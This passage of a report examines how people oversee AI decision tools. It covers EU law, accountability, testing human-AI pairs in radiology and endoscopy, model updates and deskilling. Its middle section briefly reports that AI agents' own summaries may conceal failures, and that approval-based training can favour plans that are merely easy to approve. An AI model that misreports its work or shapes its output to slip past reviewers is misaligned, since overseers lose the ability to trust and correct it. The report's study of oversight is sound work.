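Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then be open to public review, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

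The best reply to Green is that oversight has a purpose besides accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or gets a worrying diagnosis needs someone who can listen, explain the decision and change it. A named official can do this even if she makes no fewer mistakes than the algorithm. Green himself notes that automated decisions can deny people notice and a real chance to challenge them, and that some decisions call for human judgement about the individual.

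An appeal can also bring out new facts. For example, a patient who asks about her result may mention an old injury that explains the shadow on the scan.

Green answers that appeals help too few people and come too late. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people, a fifth of them appeal, and the reviewer corrects half of those decisions. Only five people get what they were owed, and they may have gone months without it. People who lack time, money or knowledge of the rules are the least likely to be among the five.

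The reply is still a good reason to name a responsible person, provided she has the power to change decisions, but it does not show that her presence makes an inaccurate system safe to use. An agency can act on both points by testing the algorithm before adopting it and giving people a reviewer to appeal to afterwards. The reviewer doesn't have to be the person who approved the original decisions, and she will probably find it easier to reverse them if she isn't.

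### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

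Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when needed, and one "over the loop", who sets its goals and reviews its overall results. It recommends combining the three and reserving individual approval for high-value cases and vulnerable people. Article 14 is stricter when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. Two competent people must then normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

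These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, which would normally include a program that reads scans.

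Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee add a token signature to every decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without legal protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score,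 and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have made a decision.

The court based its ruling on who has real authority over the decision, rather than who formally makes it. This suggests that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by placing a person between the score and the customer. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score, and frequent agreement does not prove that a reviewer has stopped thinking. If a program is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer will usually agree with it. Judging her by how often she disagrees could push her to override correct answers just to look independent.

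Someone who suffers harm may also want compensation. In most countries, a doctor is liable for negligence if her care was below the standard expected of a competent doctor, even if she used an AI. The maker of the program may also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for damage from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage. Member states must apply the directive to products sold from December 2026.

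### What a responsible person needs

It is reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for a decision only if she has the relevant facts, enough time to consider them, the power to stop or change the outcome, and protection from punishment when she overrides the program for good reasons.

The last condition means judging her by what she knew when she decided. In the example at the start of this section, she overrides the program on eight scans where it has a 75% chance of being wrong, and two of those overrides turn out to be mistakes. If the hospital punishes her for those two, she may stop overriding the program, and patients will lose the other six corrections. Her managers should ask whether her reasons were good and whether such reasons usually lead to the right decision. They should ask the same when she accepts a wrong answer from the program.

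Spatola (2026) similarly argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a public official's right to override an AI means little if overriding it slows the official down and the agency rewards speed.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's AI agents make it hard to meet any of these conditions. Their proposals, set against the four needs, include the following:

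| What the person needs | What goes wrong with current agents | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant facts | Records of the agent's steps are long and scattered, and its own report may conceal a failure | Check the agent's summary against the raw log of its actions |
| Enough time | The agent produces more than a person can review | Group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever needs no judgement |
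| Power to change the outcome | The user often gets a single proposal to accept or reject | Block consequential actions until she has verified them, and offer her alternatives |
| No penalty for justified overrides | Targets for speed or output reward quick approval | Remove those targets, and reward careful review |

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may get worse at overseeing AI by doing it, a problem that more time or better logs would not solve. A developer who no longer writes code gets less practice at the skills needed to find mistakes in it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failures. In Spatola's experiments, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers were later less able to notice even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues therefore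 want overseers to do some of their work regularly without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand.

Poor oversight could also make the AI worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, even if they are not safer. Those plans then make problems even harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not show that it is already happening.

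Mitchell and colleagues argue that even agents built to need less oversight will keep failing in situations nobody foresaw, and that training on users' preferences will not fix this if users prefer confident answers. This is a reason to keep some oversight, but it does not show that people can provide it well. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from studies of single measures, and nobody has yet tested all the proposals together. Companies competing for users may also be reluctant to adopt proposals such as cognitive forcing, which people in the meal experiment disliked.

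Some of the proposals need an organisation to carry them out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer should not benefit from approving the AI's work. A hospital can arrange this by having the program's findings reviewed by a radiologist who has no speed targets. A developer working alone with a coding agent can't, because she wants the task finished and is also the only person checking it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, therefore address separate recommendations to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them.

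If a hospital cannot give its radiologist the facts, time, power and protection she needs, its managers, not the radiologist, should be responsible for the AI program's errors. They chose the program, set the number of scans per hour and can change both.

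## Testing the combination and watching it in use

To answer for the program's errors, managers need to know how often the radiologist still gets a scan wrong with the program's help. The table of unassisted errors records only what each does alone, so managers have to test the combination itself. They then have to keep watching it, because both the radiologist and the program may change.

### A three-way test

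The test compares three results on the same kind of scans: radiologists without the program, the program by itself, and radiologists with the program. The hospital should decide at random which radiologists get the program, since volunteers may differ from the rest. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes silent deployment, in which the program also reads the scans of radiologists who cannot see its answers. The hospital stores those answers and later checks them against the truth, so it doesn't need a separate group for the AI.

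The radiologists should work at their usual pace, with the usual interruptions and consequences for mistakes. A radiologist who has ten minutes per scan in a trial but only three at work may catch errors in the trial that she would miss there.

The hospital should also split the results by whether the AI was right. Suppose two hospitals test the same program on the same 100 scans and both score 83:

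| Right answers | AI right (85 scans) | AI wrong (15 scans) | All 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Hospital A, with AI | 78 | 5 | 83 |
| Hospital B, with AI | 73 | 10 | 83 |

Both hospitals fall short of the AI's own 85, but for opposite reasons. When the AI is wrong and they would have been right alone, radiologists at hospital A follow it half the time. Those at hospital B never do, but they accept few of the AI's corrections. A more persuasive display would probably help hospital B and harm hospital A.

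### How long the test should last

A test on the first day measures how people use an AI they have just met. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm repeatedly. They define four effects, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, radiologists with different histories get these scores:

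| Access to the AI | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80 |
| For the first time this month | 86 |
| Since the first month | 83 |
| Since the first month, but withdrawn this month | 77 |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the AI for the first time, 86 − 80 = 6. The habituation effect is the change that comes with long use, 83 − 86 = −3. They add up to the global effect, 3, which is the gain the hospital will get. The skilling effect compares people who have lost the AI with people who never had it, and is 77 − 80 = −3.

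Many trials switch the AI on and off from case to case, so each radiologist reads some scans with it and some without. In this example, such a trial could compare 83 with 77 and report a gain of 6, twice the true gain of 3, because using the AI has already changed how the radiologist reads without it.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have the AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. Few hospitals have enough radiologists for this design. A smaller hospital could compare radiologists with and without the AI for several months, then briefly withdraw it from those who had it.

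### Counting eight patterns

The three-way test shows whether the pair beats both partners. To find out why it does or doesn't, the hospital can record three things about each scan: the radiologist's first judgement, the AI's answer and her final decision. Each is either right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, counts these patterns in seven sets of clinical data. In one of them, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. They made 1,548 decisions:

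| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The radiologists' first judgements were right 76.3% of the time, the AI's answers 80.2% and the final decisions 77.3%. The AI helped the radiologists a little, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

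The paper proves a simple test for complementarity. Suppose that whenever the human and the AI give the same answer, the final decision keeps it. The pair then beats both partners exactly when two conditions hold:

- When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- When the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the human is wrong more often than right.

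The first condition is the earlier rule that the pair can beat the AI only if good overrides outnumber bad ones. Similarly, the second is that the pair can beat the human's own score only if she changes more wrong answers than right ones on the AI's advice.

If people sometimes abandon an answer they shared with the AI, the hospital has to count those changes too. The knee radiologists abandoned a shared answer 12 times, and 11 of those changes were for the worse. Their final decisions therefore scored 46 below the AI's, since (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46.

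The radiologists fell short of the AI mainly because they relied on it too little. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times, and accepting 47 of those corrections would have put them ahead of the AI. They wrongly gave way to it only 21 times, and avoiding all of those mistakes would have raised their final score to 78.6%, still below the AI's. A design that made them more suspicious of the AI would therefore probably have made things worse. They needed help recognising good advice, perhaps by seeing how often the AI had been right when they disagreed with it.

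As with the table of unassisted errors, the hospital can save work by checking disagreements first. To compare the final decisions with the AI's, it needs the correct answer only for the scans where the two differ.

However, recording a first judgement forces the radiologist to judge before she sees the AI's answer, and the heart-sound trial suggested that this order may change what she decides. A hospital that normally shows the AI's answer immediately could record first judgements for a sample of scans and check whether final accuracy on them is similar to accuracy on the rest.

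### Where the pair beat both partners

In another of the datasets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 video clips, with help from a real AI. Their first judgements were right 77% of the time, the AI 73% and the final decisions 80%. They were much better than the knee radiologists at accepting corrections:

| | Knee MRI | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 91% | 64% |
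| Changed their own wrong answer when the AI was right | 16% | 77% |

The endoscopists gave up more of their right answers, but they still corrected more errors than they introduced. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 540 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 827 times. They rejected wrong advice 954 times and correct advice only 251 times.

The original experiment leaves some doubt about these counts. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had the endoscopists diagnose every clip without seeing the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, watch it again with the AI's diagnosis. The "final decision" was therefore a fresh reading, not an immediate revision. People don't always give the same answer twice, which may explain many of the 418 cases where an endoscopist's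 first answer matched the AI's but the second didn't. A group that watched the clips twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from rereading.

The 73% figure may also understate the AI's accuracy. One of the experiment's two accuracy measures counted a clip as an AI error if the endoscopist found the AI's output uncertain or did not notice it, and the 73% may come from that measure.

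The pair beat both partners in three of the seven datasets, the last three in this table:

| Dataset | AI | Human | AI alone | Final | AI rightly rejected | AI wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 | 649 |
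| Inflammation of the small bowel | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 | 9 |
| Bowel growths | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 | 251 |

In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors rejected correct advice more often than wrong advice. The paper calls this a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI can make people less ready to correct it, but the counts fit that explanation poorly. If the doctors had become less ready to correct the AI, they would often have given up right answers when it was wrong. In the four failures they kept 85% to 91% of those answers, compared with 78% for ulcerative colitis and 64% for bowel growths, where the pair succeeded.

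A simpler explanation is that doctors in most of these studies tended to keep their own answers, as people did in the ten-dataset study. In the colitis study, doctors accepted only 34% of the corrections they needed, about the same share as in the failures on bleeding and inflammation. They still beat the AI because they were more accurate to begin with. Erosion might still develop over months of use, which these counts can't show.

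The paper recommends adding friction, for example by having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. But it describes all seven studies as already using this order, and in the four failures the doctors' main problem was that they gave the AI's answer too little weight.

Five of the seven AIs were simulated, including those in all four failures. A simulated AI's mistakes may look different from a real program's, and doctors may find them easier or harder to spot. The largest gain, on X-rays, rests on only 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists.

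### When an update changes where the AI fails

Even a good test applies only to the version of the program that the hospital tested. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a 95% accurate AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so what she learned about when to trust it is now wrong.

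In one test, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted its label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, so accepting every label would have earned nothing on average. She could instead work out the answer herself, which was always correct but earned nothing. The only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

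Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got an updated AI that was 85% accurate. They did better than workers who kept the old version if the update made no new kinds of error, but worse if it failed on new kinds of object, because they then had to learn its weaknesses again.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version is right on 85 of 100 scans and the new one on 90, including 78 of the original 85, the score is 78 ÷ 85, or about 92%. The new version makes seven new errors on scans where the radiologist may have learned to trust the program.

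Ordinary retraining doesn't protect compatibility. In six comparisons on predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, the compatibility score ranged from 40% to 76%, although the new version was better overall each time. These updates were drastic, increasing the training examples from 200 to 5,000, so a typical update may be less disruptive. Developers can penalize the new version during training for each error on a case that the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that fitting the penalty to each user produced gains that varied widely between users.

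Later work suggests that users may not notice the change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the team's performance eventually returns to its earlier level as users learn how the new version behaves, but they may make avoidable errors in the meantime. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that a redesigned screen or a recalibrated confidence score can mislead users in the same way, even if the model stays the same.

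A hospital that buys its program can't retrain it, but it can run the new version silently beside the old one before switching. It can then calculate the compatibility score and review the scans where the new version introduces errors. If these scans have something in common, such as coming from one type of scanner, the hospital can delay the update or tell radiologists which scans need extra care, instead of only warning them that the program has changed.

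After the switch, the hospital needs to know whether radiologists catch the new errors. Real errors may be too rare to show this quickly, so the hospital can take past scans with confirmed diagnoses, attach a wrong AI finding to each and mix them into the day's work, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands for its coding agent. If radiologists catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If they catch fewer than before the update, they may be trusting the new version where they shouldn't.

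Planted errors have to be rare, because radiologists who see them every hour will start looking for them. The errors must never reach a patient's record. Radiologists should know that tests take place, but not which scans are tests. The hospital should also include past scans on which the AI is right and radiologists often disagree with it. Otherwise, a radiologist who rejects everything the AI says will get a perfect score.

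### Whether people lose their own skill

The radiologist may also change, even if the AI is not updated. As Mitchell and colleagues warned, someone who always has an AI's help may lose some of the skill needed to notice its mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Working without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of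 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics have proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the endoscopists may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers' adjustments may not have fully removed the differences between patients. The study also lacked data on how long the endoscopists spent looking while they withdrew the camera.

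The results on days with the AI add to these doubts. Detection on those days was 25.3%, higher than on days without the AI but lower than before the AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this, but so could a busier clinic or different patients, which would lower detection on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if skill did fall, trials that compare days with and without AI may have exaggerated AI's benefit. Here, such a comparison would show a benefit of 2.9 points, although detection had fallen since the AI was introduced.

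A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before that period and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced ones went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist had done each examination.

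The trial doesn't rule out a loss. The experienced endoscopists' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI also made no clear difference to this group while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. This evidence justifies measuring skill, but not yet assuming that AI destroys it.

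To measure whether radiologists' unaided accuracy falls, the hospital needs results from unaided work before the launch and at regular intervals afterwards, ideally with a comparison group that has never had the AI. It has to pool results from several radiologists because one person's will be too noisy. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% requires about 1,100 unaided scans before the launch and 1,100 after.

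If unaided accuracy falls, the hospital can extend the period without AI to several weeks. A quick recovery would suggest that people had come to rely on the AI's marks and needed time to start searching for themselves again. If accuracy stays low, they need retraining and more regular unaided practice.

### When the human begins to subtract accuracy

Even if the radiologist keeps all her skill, the program may improve until her overrides do more harm than good. Suppose the program gets 85 of 100 scans right. She overrides it 12 times, correctly in eight cases and wrongly in four, so the pair scores 89. A new version then corrects six of the eight errors she used to catch, and scores 91 alone. If she judges the scans as before, only two of her overrides are now right and four are still wrong, so the pair still scores 89, two fewer than the program alone.

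A hospital that watched only the pair's accuracy would see no change. If it watched only the number of overrides, it would see a drop from 12 to 6 and might conclude that she had learned to trust the program. It would discover that she now lowers the score by two only if it compared the pair with the AI alone or counted good and bad overrides separately.

The rate at which people override an AI is hard to interpret on its own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used records from a working hospital system to track over 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists. The radiologists worked with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking.

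Follow-up scans provide some evidence about whether overrides were right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of those overrides were probably mistakes. But 54% is not an error rate, because treatment can clear a clot within that time and patients who have another scan may not be typical.

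Goldsmith-Pinkham also found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported while others accepted nearly all of them. A hospital average could therefore hide a radiologist who overrides the AI too often and another who no longer checks its findings.

If bad overrides outnumber good ones, the hospital should first check which errors the overrides caused and prevented, since preventing a few deaths may be worth many false alarms. It can then look for the kinds of scan where overrides still help. For example, radiologists might keep the final say on patients with earlier surgery, while the program's answer is final on routine scans if the law allows it. The hospital should still send a random sample of those routine scans to a radiologist who cannot see the program's answer, to find out if a later update, a new scanner or a different group of patients has made radiologists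 more accurate than the program again.
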